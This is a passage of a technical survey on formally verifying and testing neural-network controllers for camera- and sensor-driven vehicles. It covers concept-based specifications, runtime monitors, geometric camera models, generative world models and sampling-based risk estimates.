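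To attack a rule, the method replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of truth. One option is to define "and" as the minimum and "not" as 1 minus the score. If an image scores 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign, the rule that red octagonal objects are stop signs is violated to degree min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7. An ordinary gradient attack can then raise this number.

The paper proves that adding concepts to a rule can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a successful attack, and presents this as a smaller search space. But this doesn't make the search easier, since the attack must now keep the scores for "red" and "octagonal" high while lowering the score for "stop sign". The experiments are only planned, so nobody has yet shown that the method finds more useful faults than an ordinary attack.

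### Vision-language models as a source of concepts

Training a concept neuron requires labelled images for each concept. A vision-language model can replace these labels with a written description. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. An engineer can therefore measure how strongly an image shows wheels by comparing its list with the list for a phrase such as "a photo containing wheels".

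Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to check an image classifier with rules such as

if the classifier outputs "truck" then wheels > ears

where the comparison means that the image matches "wheels" better than "ears". Putting CLIP itself into the proof would have made the problem much larger. They instead fitted a linear map from the classifier's last hidden layer to CLIP's numbers, so that the classifier's own neurons could be compared with the text. As with Cheng's characterizer, the verifier then only had to analyse what follows that layer, here a single linear layer. Each check took at most a few seconds.

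The rules held only in small regions of neuron values, and the regions where every rule held each contained a single point. Larger regions, drawn around the values of all images classified as trucks, included violations, many of which Mangal and colleagues attributed to noise. The proof also depends on the fitted map, which explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test images.

A steering property could be "if the controller steers hard left, then 'a road bending left' must match the image better than 'a road bending right'". Current vision-language models may be poorly suited to this. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) notes that they still struggle with complex spatial relationships, and steering depends on where things are. *Attack logics, not outputs* adds that text can blur small visual differences, such as that between a circle and an octagon.

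Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend using these large general-purpose models as aids whose output other tools check, rather than relying on their judgements unchecked. The models could, for example, propose rules and test scenes for people and formal tools to review. That seems right for verification too, because a mistake in a proposed rule is easier to catch than a mistake in a network that decides where the rule applies.

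### Counterexamples that fool only the auxiliary network

An attack on the obstacle rule searches for an image where g detects an obstacle and p is low. It can start from a picture of a wall and change the pixels until the controller wrongly outputs a low p. It can also start from an empty street, where p is correctly low, and change the pixels until g wrongly detects an obstacle. The suffix outputs 0 in both cases, even though the controller's output is correct in the second.

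According to *Attack logics, not outputs*, fooling the concept outputs should generally be easier than breaking the network's logic, because those outputs are already imperfect. Attacks tend to find the easier of the two, so a person has to check which one each counterexample shows. Requiring g to exceed 0 by a margin removes some doubtful cases, but also excludes real obstacles that g detects only weakly.

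The auxiliary network is unnecessary when a person has labelled the image and the attack can change each pixel only slightly. A photograph labelled as showing a wall still shows the wall after such an attack, so the rule for that neighbourhood is that p must stay above 0.1. An auxiliary network is needed for images that nobody has labelled, such as those from a generative model.

### How the error rate enters the claim

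A proof is more dangerous when the auxiliary network misses something, because the rule then doesn't apply to that image. Suppose that 20% of the frames on a route show a strong right bend, and that a characterizer misses 5% of these bends and wrongly reports a bend in 2% of the other frames. Out of 10,000 frames, we would expect:

| Characterizer's output | Road bends right | Road doesn't bend right |
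|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1,900 | 160 |
| "No" | 100 | 7,840 |

Suppose a verifier has proved that the controller never steers far left when the output is "yes". Then the controller obeys the rule in every frame in the top row. It also can't break the rule in the 7,840 frames at the bottom right, because the road doesn't bend right in them. It could break the rule only in the 100 frames with missed bends, so it obeys the rule in at least 99% of frames.

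Cheng and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all frames that are missed cases. They also require the driving network to behave safely on every training image the characterizer misses.

The 99% guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof covers only 95% of the frames that show a right bend. At 20 frames per second, an hour of driving would include about 720 right-bend frames that the proof doesn't cover. The overall figure can even be meaningless. If only 1% of frames showed a right bend, a characterizer that always answered "no" would also give a 99% guarantee, although the proof would be vacuous. Engineers should report the miss rate among the frames the rule is meant to cover.

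The miss rate is an estimate. If the 5% came from 20 misses in 400 test images, the true rate could be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, which lowers the overall guarantee to 98.6%. With no misses in 300 images, one could claim a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million images of right bends without a miss. All these figures assume that the test images resemble those the car will meet, and none holds if an attacker chooses the image.

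The proof also covers only frames whose neuron values stay within the recorded ranges. If 0.5% of frames produce values outside them, the guarantee falls from 99% to 98.5%. These frames are less worrying than the missed bends because the car's software detects them and can slow the car down.

Two auxiliary networks together can miss fewer bends than one. If each misses 5% of bends and their errors are unrelated, they both miss only 0.25% of bends. A verifier can prove the rule separately for each network, which covers every bend that at least one of them detects. The benefit is smaller if their errors are related. For example, if 3% of bends are too hard for either network to detect, the combined miss rate is at least 3%.

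Zheng and colleagues also recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its evidence is poor. If "unknown" counts as "yes", the rule covers more bends, but the controller must also satisfy it on more images where the road may not bend.

### Shared neurons and shared mistakes

The bound of 1 − γ counts every missed frame as a violation of the rule. In practice, the controller will hopefully handle most of them correctly. If it steers properly on 99 of the 100 missed bends, it breaks the rule on only one frame in 10,000.

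Sharing neurons undermines this hope, because Cheng's characterizer reads values that the driving network also uses to steer. If the earlier layers make a right bend look like a left bend, the car may steer left while the characterizer outputs "no". The car would then leave the road even though the proof remains valid. Most of the 100 missed frames could be violations for this reason.

Mangal and colleagues give an example of a shared mistake. Their classifier labelled a picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP correctly recognised a plane from the picture, but when its text comparison used the classifier's neurons instead, the result was also "ship".

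*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens in a similar classifier. It attributes an error to the shared layers if CLIP gave one answer for the picture and another for the classifier's neurons, which was the case for about 40% of ordinary errors and 90% of those caused by adversarial attacks. In the remaining cases the neurons still indicated the right answer but the final layer produced the wrong one, so an auxiliary network reading the same neurons could have caught the error.

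A characterizer is therefore good at finding inconsistencies within the driving network, much like the rule that links p to the steering, but it is a weak check on whether the network represents the scene correctly, especially under attack.

A separate specification network is a better check than a characterizer, but it isn't fully independent, because two networks trained on similar photographs can both miss a hazard that the photographs lack. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) warns that a second implementation of the same function adds less confidence than people often assume. If a verifier can't finish analysing two full networks, the characterizer may be the only option, and its miss rate should be measured on difficult and altered images as well as ordinary ones.

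### Checking perception while the vehicle moves

An auxiliary network can also run on the vehicle. Mavridou and colleagues describe a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that must follow its path until it reaches a traffic cone. The auxiliary network, CLIP, scores how well each image matches the captions "on the path" and "at the cone", and a caption counts as true if its score is above 0.4. A small program then checks whether the sequence of true and false values meets the requirement. This is still a research idea with one worked example.

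Hu and colleagues tested a monitor that compares the concepts found in a new image with those typical of correct and incorrect classifications. It identified both ordinary errors and attacks with about 80% accuracy. A monitor with that accuracy would raise many false alarms when used with a good classifier. Mangal's classifier, for example, was right on 96.73% of test images. If a monitor recognised 80% of that classifier's errors and 80% of its correct answers, 10,000 images would produce about 260 justified alarms and 1,930 false ones.

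Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, step in only when necessary, and catch the dangers that matter, but that no monitor which interprets the scene for itself can do all three. The last two aims require sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complicated to verify.

The established Simplex architecture doesn't solve this. It runs a complicated controller alongside a simpler, verified one that takes over when the vehicle gets close to danger. But both usually depend on the same perception software, so if that software fails to detect a wall, the backup controller gets no information about the wall either.

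In the Certified Control architecture, the main controller has to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe. This evidence, called a certificate, contains sensor readings that the controller selects but can't forge, because the sensor signs them digitally. Since evidence is often much easier to check than to find, a small monitor can check the certificate, and it blocks the action if the check fails.

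Jackson and colleagues demonstrated this with a lidar on a one-tenth-scale model car. To continue ahead, the controller submits a certificate made up of lidar points spread across the lane. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres in each direction and a box half a metre wide and high stands in the lane. The monitor rejects the certificate without having to recognise the box, because any points on the box are too close and leaving them out makes the gap too large.

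This division of work helps in snow. A simple monitor might mistake snowflakes for obstacles, and software that filters them out is hard to verify. Here the controller does the filtering, and a filtering mistake can't hide a large obstacle. In tests with confetti as snow, the monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear and rejected them when the researchers made the controller filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. It had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller.

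The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gap in both width and height, so a thin overhead wire of any length could fall outside the guarantee. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Camera images make weaker certificates, because a pixel doesn't measure distance. For lane lines, the monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with OpenPilot, it caught several lane-detection errors, but it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a camera that delivers 20 images per second. A bright line on a concrete barrier could still pass as a lane marking, so Jackson and colleagues added lidar points to show that the line lay on the ground. The added check caught a raised strip of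 tape that looked like a lane line in the camera image. The monitor still relied on the controller's estimate of where the ground was.

The architecture is poorly suited to end-to-end networks such as DroNet, which gives no evidence for either of its outputs. Jackson and colleagues assume that a designer can justify the controller's decisions with a logical argument, which nobody can do for such a network. A drone with a lidar could still use their obstacle check. Separate software could select the lidar points, since the monitor's check doesn't rely on that software being correct. The drone would fly fast only when the monitor accepted the certificate, so its speed limit would depend on measured distances instead of on p.

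## From a single image to safety over a whole flight or drive

Obeying the central DroNet rule on every frame is neither sufficient nor necessary for a drone to avoid collisions. A drone that obeys it can still fly straight at an obstacle it misjudges, as described earlier, or drift into a wall. Suppose it flies down the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, always reports p = 0.05, and always steers 4 degrees to the right, so that its path runs 4 degrees off the corridor's direction. The rule allows 5 degrees, but the drone reaches the wall after about 14 metres. A drone can also break the rule and stay safe, for example by turning sharply above an empty square, where there is nothing to hit.

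Collisions depend on the closed loop, the cycle in which each command moves the vehicle and so changes the next image:

next state = motion(state, controller(camera(state)))

The state is a short list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. Engineers usually have good equations for the motion, and verifiers can handle many controllers. The camera is the hard part because nobody has a formula that turns a position on a real street into an image.

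### What a few bad frames do to the flight

DroNet's smoothing formula puts each new yaw command halfway between the previous command and the angle computed from the current frame. Suppose the drone is flying straight and the network suddenly outputs s = 1, a 90-degree turn. After n such frames in a row, the command is

(1 − 0.5ⁿ) · 90°

| Bad frames in a row | Yaw command | Sideways drift at 1 m/s |
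|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 7 cm |
| 2 | 67.5° | 14 cm |
| 3 | 78.75° | 20 cm |

The last column assumes 20 frames per second, a correct output of 0 after the bad frames, and a drone that turns instantly to each commanded heading. A real drone turns more slowly, so it would drift less.

At 5 metres per second, one bad frame is harmless unless something is very close, but three in a row move the drone almost a metre sideways, enough to hit a lamp post. Such a run is plausible because neighbouring frames look alike. A requirement such as "never three violations in a row" would capture the danger better than the single-image rule, but checking it requires a model of how each frame depends on the previous one.

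### Deriving the rule from a proof about the whole drive

The 5-degree limit is a round number chosen by hand. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) instead derives its rule from a proof that a car never hits the one in front. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper's network reads the positions and speeds of nearby cars, not images, and chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

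The derivation has four steps:

1. Describe the loop. The car in front may brake at any moment, with a deceleration of up to B. The network decides at least once every T seconds, and its own car's brakes can always deliver a deceleration of at least b.
2. Find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Here it is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching.
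3. Prove that the invariant survives every step. It then holds for a drive of any length.
4. Extract the condition on a single decision that the proof relies on. A technique called ModelPlex does this.

If the car would still be moving when the next decision is due, the resulting rule permits an acceleration a only when

gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the third gives its braking distance after that. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front.

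Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, T is 1 second, and b and B are both 5 metres per second squared. The following car may keep the same speed only if the gap is more than 30 metres, and may accelerate at 5 metres per second squared only if the gap is more than 65 metres. It may brake at any gap. If its own brakes might deliver only 3 metres per second squared, keeping the same speed requires a gap of more than 90 metres.

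Like the properties in earlier sections, this rule requires the network's choice to satisfy a formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. The formula contains squares of speeds, so the reduction to linear inequalities cannot express it exactly. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a verifier that accepts polynomials and can list every region of inputs where the network breaks the rule. They then simulated the car from one point in each region to see whether it crashed.

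| Network | Verification time | Regions that break the rule | Crashes, ordinary driver in front | Crashes, front car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 h | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second, trained with more emergency braking | 1.9 h | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

Even here, most violations of the first network's rule did not lead to a crash in simulation, because the rule guards against the worst behaviour of the front car. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes behind an ordinary driver.

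The second network looks worse in the table because the simulations started from states chosen for its failures there, and because its check covered up to five cars instead of two. In 1,000 random test runs behind a braking car, it never crashed, while the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 under somewhat harsher assumptions about its brakes. The second network is a good example of what testing misses, since the random runs found none of its thousands of crashes.

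Prebet and colleagues attribute the first network's failures to the training simulator, in which other cars rarely braked hard and the brakes on the network's own car always worked at full power.

The derived rule can also correct a faulty network's actions while it drives. A monitor replaces any forbidden action with braking, while a shield replaces it with the permitted action that the network scores highest. Either one cut the first network's crash rate behind a braking car from 99.6% to 0%. The shield kept the car's speed constant in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitor never did.

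The simulator itself caused some crashes. In 181 of the second network's 4,852 crash cases, and 40 of the 8,713, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator computes motion in short time steps, and shortening those steps eliminated these crashes. The simulator's default "brake" action also doesn't always slow the car. It lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15. A proof about the written specification would not have applied to that car.

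A similar rule for a drone would limit its speed according to the true distance to the nearest obstacle. DroNet does not output this distance, and any estimate of it from an image can be wrong.

### Scoring perception errors by their consequences

Under the highway rule, the same error can also be harmless at one distance and dangerous at another. Suppose a camera system overestimates the gap by 5 metres, with the speeds and brakes of the first example. At a true gap of 100 metres, the error doesn't matter because every action is permitted. At a true gap of 28 metres, the system estimates 33, so continuing appears safe when only braking is safe. Ordinary training with mean squared error penalises both errors equally.

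In 2022, Corso and colleagues developed risk-driven design for aircraft that must detect and avoid other aircraft. For a given state and perception error, they estimate how bad the closed-loop outcome is likely to be. They add a term based on this estimate to the training loss, and generate extra training images in the states where errors are most dangerous.

For the drone, this would mean penalising a low p much more heavily when a wall is 2 metres ahead than when it is 30. The score would also depend on the drone's speed, which p does not include. The scores come from a model of the vehicle and of its later perception errors, so they are only as accurate as that model. The method makes perception safer on average, but does not prove that any flight is safe.

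### NNLander-VeriF: a camera made of geometry

A runway is one of the few scenes simple enough for an exact camera formula. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses such a formula to reduce the safety of a landing aircraft to thousands of robustness queries. The aircraft flies towards the runway at a constant 25 metres per second, and a neural network controls how fast it pitches up or down. The network has two layers of 128 neurons, and its input is a 16 by 16 binary image that shows only the runway's two edge lines.

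**The camera as a network.** In an ideal pinhole camera, the position of a point in the image depends on its sideways offset divided by its distance. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. Each line takes four numbers, ζ₁ to ζ₄, and they add a fifth, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, for use in a later step.

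With these coordinates, drawing the runway only requires deciding which pixels the line passes through. A pixel is on if the line crosses at least one of its four edges. A line segment crosses an edge when its two ends lie on opposite sides of the edge, and the edge's two ends lie on opposite sides of the segment. Each "which side" test is a weighted sum of the five numbers, and its sign gives the answer. To compare two signs, the network computes

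|a + b| − |a| − |b|

which is 0 when a and b have the same sign and negative when they differ. For a = 2 and b = 3 it gives 0, and for a = 2 and b = −3 it gives −4. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for both lines in a 16 by 16 image. The weights follow from the camera's geometry, so this part needs no training. It serves as a prefix network that takes the aircraft's state as input, and the combined network maps that state directly to a pitch command.

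**From landing safety to single queries.** The next step divides the state space into 16³ = 4,096 cells and builds a finite-state machine with one state per cell. To find where the aircraft can go from a cell, the method computes the next state from the cell's centre and adds a margin to cover the cell's other points. One part of the margin covers the spread of starting points, and the other covers differences in the network's command within the cell.

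Bounding those differences directly would be expensive and imprecise, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry work backwards. They assume that the command anywhere in a cell differs from the command at its centre by at most μ, then use a model checker to test whether the finite-state machine can reach an unsafe cell. They raised μ in steps from 0.1 and settled on 1.1. What remains is one query per cell:

for all ζ in the cell: |command(ζ) − command(centre)| ≤ 1.1

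This is a local reachability property, which an ordinary verifier can check. If it holds in every cell, the real commands stay within the margin built into the finite-state machine, so the aircraft avoids the unsafe region too. The method is sound but not complete, because the margins can create a path to the unsafe region that no real flight would take.

Building and checking the finite-state machine took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on μ. The verifier, PeregriNN, took an average of 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days on one machine. The published running times cover 100 random cells and the first 500 cells. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network is safe.

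The experiment checked a much narrower property than a safe landing: that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region, around an altitude of 200 metres with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). The method could in principle handle "the aircraft eventually lands" or "it stops before the end of the runway", but the experiment tested neither. The model checker also searched only 20 steps ahead (2 seconds, or about 50 metres of flight), whereas the simulated landing took around 1,000.

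The limit on commands is loose as well. A difference of 1.1 radians per second changes the pitch by about 6 degrees in a single time step of 0.1 seconds. This makes each query easier to pass but the finite-state machine harder to verify. With the published formulas and a cell radius of 1, the total margin is about 8 pixels in each direction, on an image only 16 pixels wide. Almost every cell should then be reachable within a few steps, so the implementation probably used smaller values than the formulas give. The printed algorithm also mistakenly overwrites each cell's result with the next one, so it would report "safe" whenever the last cell passes.

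Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network produces exactly the same images as the pinhole camera. This cannot be true, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously, while a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. The network also turns a pixel on only when a line crosses one of the pixel's edges, so it would miss a runway line so distant that it fits inside one pixel. Both problems look fixable.

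The larger gap is between the pinhole camera and a real one. The model has no noise, clouds, shadows or other markings on the ground, and the aircraft never encounters wind or turns away from the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle noise and needs more computation as the number of pixels grows. At DroNet's resolution, drawing a single line would take about 2.7 million ReLUs, more than five times as many neurons as DroNet has, and there is no comparable rule for drawing a street.

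### Scenes made of moving parts

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends the geometric approach to scenes in which several objects move separately. The method divides an image into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and specifies how each object moves when the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the moving end of the first.

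If the first link's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's between 10 and 13, the method calculates lower and upper bounds for each pixel of each link, both as linear functions of the movement. It then layers the links over the background, with nearer objects covering farther ones, and passes the combined bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. This produces a region that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that region.

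The bounds are sound if the picture consists of flat pieces that shift and rotate. Estornell and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated environments where this is true, such as Acrobot and a pole balanced on a cart. This does not hold on a street, where a drone flying past a parked car gradually sees a different side of it. The regions also grow looser over time, because each step adds its own approximation to those of earlier steps.

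### Bounding the perception error instead of the image

Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Hsieh and colleagues (2022) replaced the perception network with a simple description of its errors, for example "the estimated distance from the lane centre is within 0.3 metres of the true one". The verifier then checks the controller against every estimate the description allows. The description can vary across the state space, and they chose it so that the closed loop would be safe. Their case studies were a lane-keeping car and a farm robot.

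Whether errors build up over time depends on how the controller responds to them. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor r and adds a new error of at most w:

deviation after the step ≤ r · (deviation before) + w

| Factor r | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the controller corrects deviations | 8.8 w | 10 w |
| 1, nothing corrects them | 20 w | 100 w |
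| 1.1, deviations grow | 57 w | 138,000 w |

A controller that steers back towards the lane centre can tolerate errors indefinitely. With an unstable controller, even tiny errors make the bounds useless within seconds, since 100 steps take five seconds at 20 frames per second.

The weak point is the claim that the error stays within 0.3 metres. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that engineers test such claims on sample images and have no proof that they hold for other images. Rare exceptions matter over a whole drive. If one frame in a thousand has a larger error, and these frames occur independently, there is a 70% chance of at least one in a minute. One such frame may not cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

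DroNet doesn't estimate its position, so there is no position error to bound. One could instead bound the difference between its steering and a reference controller's steering in the same state, but this requires test images labelled with their states.

### Image generators inside the loop

A generative model can also stand in for the camera. It takes the vehicle's state as well as a latent vector, so the image changes as the vehicle moves. The networks in the earlier section on realistic images took only a latent vector.

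Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the setup. The generator, a GAN, takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two latent numbers, and outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image. A second network estimates the position and heading from this image, and a simple formula computes the steering. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. To make verification feasible, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller generator to imitate the original and divided the starting states into a 128-by-128 grid of cells.

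Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second and has to stop in time. The network receives a simulated 32-by-32-pixel camera image 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each cell that the car never hits the obstacle, whatever image the GAN produces.

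The main difficulty is the number of steps. A verifier usually encloses the possible states after each step in a box. The box includes some states that the car can't reach, and the verifier carries these into the next step, so the boxes grow faster than the true range of states. Over the 238 steps of the braking problem, they can become too large to prove safety. Cai and colleagues reduced the growth by analysing several steps together as one large network, which preserves the connections between the steps, but they still reached no answer for 38% of the cells.

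Akinwande and colleagues solved the rest. They first simulate many trajectories from each cell to look for a crash. If they find none, they calculate boxes forwards in time and split the cell where the boxes are too loose. For the cells that remain, they also work backwards from a crash to calculate which states could lead to one, then show that the forward boxes don't overlap with those states.

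| Camera model | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The backward analysis verified 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, more than any other part of the procedure. Analysing many steps at once verified only three.

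A crash is possible in 3,464 cells, or 35% of the total, mostly because the car cannot brake hard enough. Its maximum deceleration in this model is about 7.9 metres per second squared, so even with full braking from the first moment, it cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. The controller is responsible for only a small share of the cells where a crash is possible.

The result holds for the images the GAN can produce, but these are poor matches for simulator images from the same states, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.449. They reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose much of its structure.

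### World models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a vehicle's sensors will show. Two recent studies use small world models in place of a GAN, and their conclusions about randomness differ.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the GAN's latent numbers, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that these numbers have no physical meaning, so a verifier must allow for a wide range of them, including some that produce images no camera would take. During training, they cover small patches of each real image to see how much the controller's action changes, and give more weight to the pixels that affect it more. They also penalize the model when the controller responds differently to the real image and the generated one.

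On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its requirement were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower with this deterministic model than with a GAN. The model also followed the original system more closely than the GAN did. On the three control tasks, trajectories with generated images differed from those with the original images by at most 0.8% of the state range, on average over 20 steps. On the braking car the difference was 4.45%, not much better than the GAN's 5.26%.

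The image model and controller still caused most of the looseness in the bounds, 67% to 78% by Geng and colleagues' estimate, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The share from the image model and controller was lower for small starting regions, because the images hardly vary within them. Geng and colleagues therefore split each undecided region along whichever part of the state most changes the controller's later actions. This reduced the undecided share in the cart-and-pole task from 22% to 8%, but in the braking task, which covers only 2 seconds of driving, 56% was still undecided after 800 seconds.

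When Geng and colleagues gave too much weight to the training penalty based on the controller's responses, the model's images became much less accurate, while the controller's actions stayed about right. The model had learned what one controller reacts to rather than what the camera shows. A proof that uses such a model would be hard to reuse after retraining the controller.

A deterministic model also cannot represent the same street at both noon and dusk. Akinwande and colleagues keep this variation by using a model in which the state determines the geometry of the image and a few latent numbers, each tied to a physical quantity such as lighting, adjust its appearance. A range of values for these numbers then corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can describe.

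Their colour model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN it replaces, and its images scored 0.823 for similarity to simulator images, compared with 0.489 for the GAN's. With it they decided more than 80% of the cells in the colour version of the braking problem, for which nobody had previously published results. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the original perception network, which uses the attention layers found in transformers, with a convolutional one. Given 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells for the convolutional network and only 10 for an attention network of the original size, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

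The proof lets the latent numbers change freely from one frame to the next. A car that is safe under these conditions is also safe when the light stays constant. But the search may find a crash that happens only if the light changes 20 times a second, so an engineer should check whether it also occurs with fixed latent numbers.

Both studies trained and tested their models on simulated images and acknowledge that their proofs apply only to the system with the generated images. Neither proves a bound on how much the generated images differ from those of a real camera.

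### Proving safety from sampled starting points

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes a bound on the gap between the image generator and the real camera. For every state and every real condition, some latent vector must make the generator produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. The verifier considers every image within ε of any generated image, so if the assumption is true, the proof also holds for the real camera.

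They also avoid proving safety for every starting state. Instead they sample starting states at random and use α,β-CROWN to prove for each one that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps under all latent vectors. If a share V of N samples passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

V − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With the paper's 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.03, so the formula would guarantee safety for only 97% of starts even if every sample passed. An exact calculation for the case with no failures gives 99.85%, so the formula is quite conservative. Reducing its margin to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million samples, each with its own proof.

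Ma and colleagues also trained their controllers to be easier to verify. They penalised the controller when the verifier's bounds on the vehicle's position spread too quickly, and increased K gradually during training. In a flight simulator, a driving simulator and a miniature city with a one-tenth-scale car, this raised the share of starts guaranteed to be safe well above what three earlier methods achieved. This share can only fall as K grows, because the bounds widen with every step and the vehicle has more time to leave its lane.

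The assumption about ε is the weakest part. Ma and colleagues say it requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator in practice, but neither establishes a value for ε. The assumption must also hold for conditions that are missing from the data. For the miniature city, they adapted the generator with only 400 photographs, and its output was 8 by 16 pixels.

### Estimating risk from whole trajectories

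Instead of proving safety, one can run the closed loop many times. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) records how close each run came to breaking the requirement, as well as whether it did. Its main example is a one-tenth-scale car that uses lidar to drive around a hallway corner. If the car must stay at least a certain distance from the walls, a run's score is the car's smallest distance from the walls during the run minus the required distance, so the score is negative if the car came too close.

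They summarise the scores by value-at-risk, the shortfall that at least 90% of runs stay below. A value of −0.09 means that at least nine runs in ten kept at least 9 centimetres more distance than required. A value of 0.12 means that about one run in ten fell short by 12 centimetres or more. To allow for sampling error, they use a slightly higher percentile, roughly the 91.6th instead of the 90th for 50,000 runs and 95% confidence.

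Cleaveland and colleagues tested six controllers with three models of the lidar. The first was ideal apart from some noise, the second had 5 of its 21 beams fail at random, as happens with reflective surfaces, and the third was a GAN trained on real lidar readings. All six controllers had been trained on the ideal lidar and had negative, and so acceptable, values with it. With either of the other models, all six had positive values. The controller with the best value on the ideal lidar (−0.091) had the worst on the GAN (0.122). The best one on the GAN had ranked fifth on the ideal lidar, so results in the simple simulator would have been a poor basis for choosing a controller.

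They also prove how far a risk estimate can change between a model and the real system:

risk in reality ≤ risk in the model + Δ

Here Δ is the largest distance between matching trajectories of the two systems. One can calculate it from how much the motion, the controller and the sensor amplify small differences, but a value calculated this way grows at every step, as in the earlier table. If the closed loop always corrects deviations, Δ stays within a fixed limit.

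Measuring Δ from runs gave valid but very loose bounds. Cleaveland and colleagues ran the car 5,000 times from matching starts in two simulations, one with the failing beams and one with the GAN. For the best controller, the worst 10% of runs with the GAN averaged a shortfall of 0.10 metres, while the bound was 2.89 metres. Treating the difference between trajectories as random instead of using its maximum lowered the bound to 1.63 metres. This version needs a risk measure for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. The average of the worst 10% has this property, but value-at-risk does not, although the study uses the bound for both.

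Results carried over better for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. The controllers with higher risk in 5,000 runs of a simple model also had higher risk in 300 runs of a detailed physics simulator.

Neither vehicle steered by camera, but the method treats the controller and sensor as a black box, so it would work for DroNet without any model of the images. The flights could be real, which would remove the gap between model and camera for the places and conditions they cover. However, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash would take about 30,000 flights without a crash.
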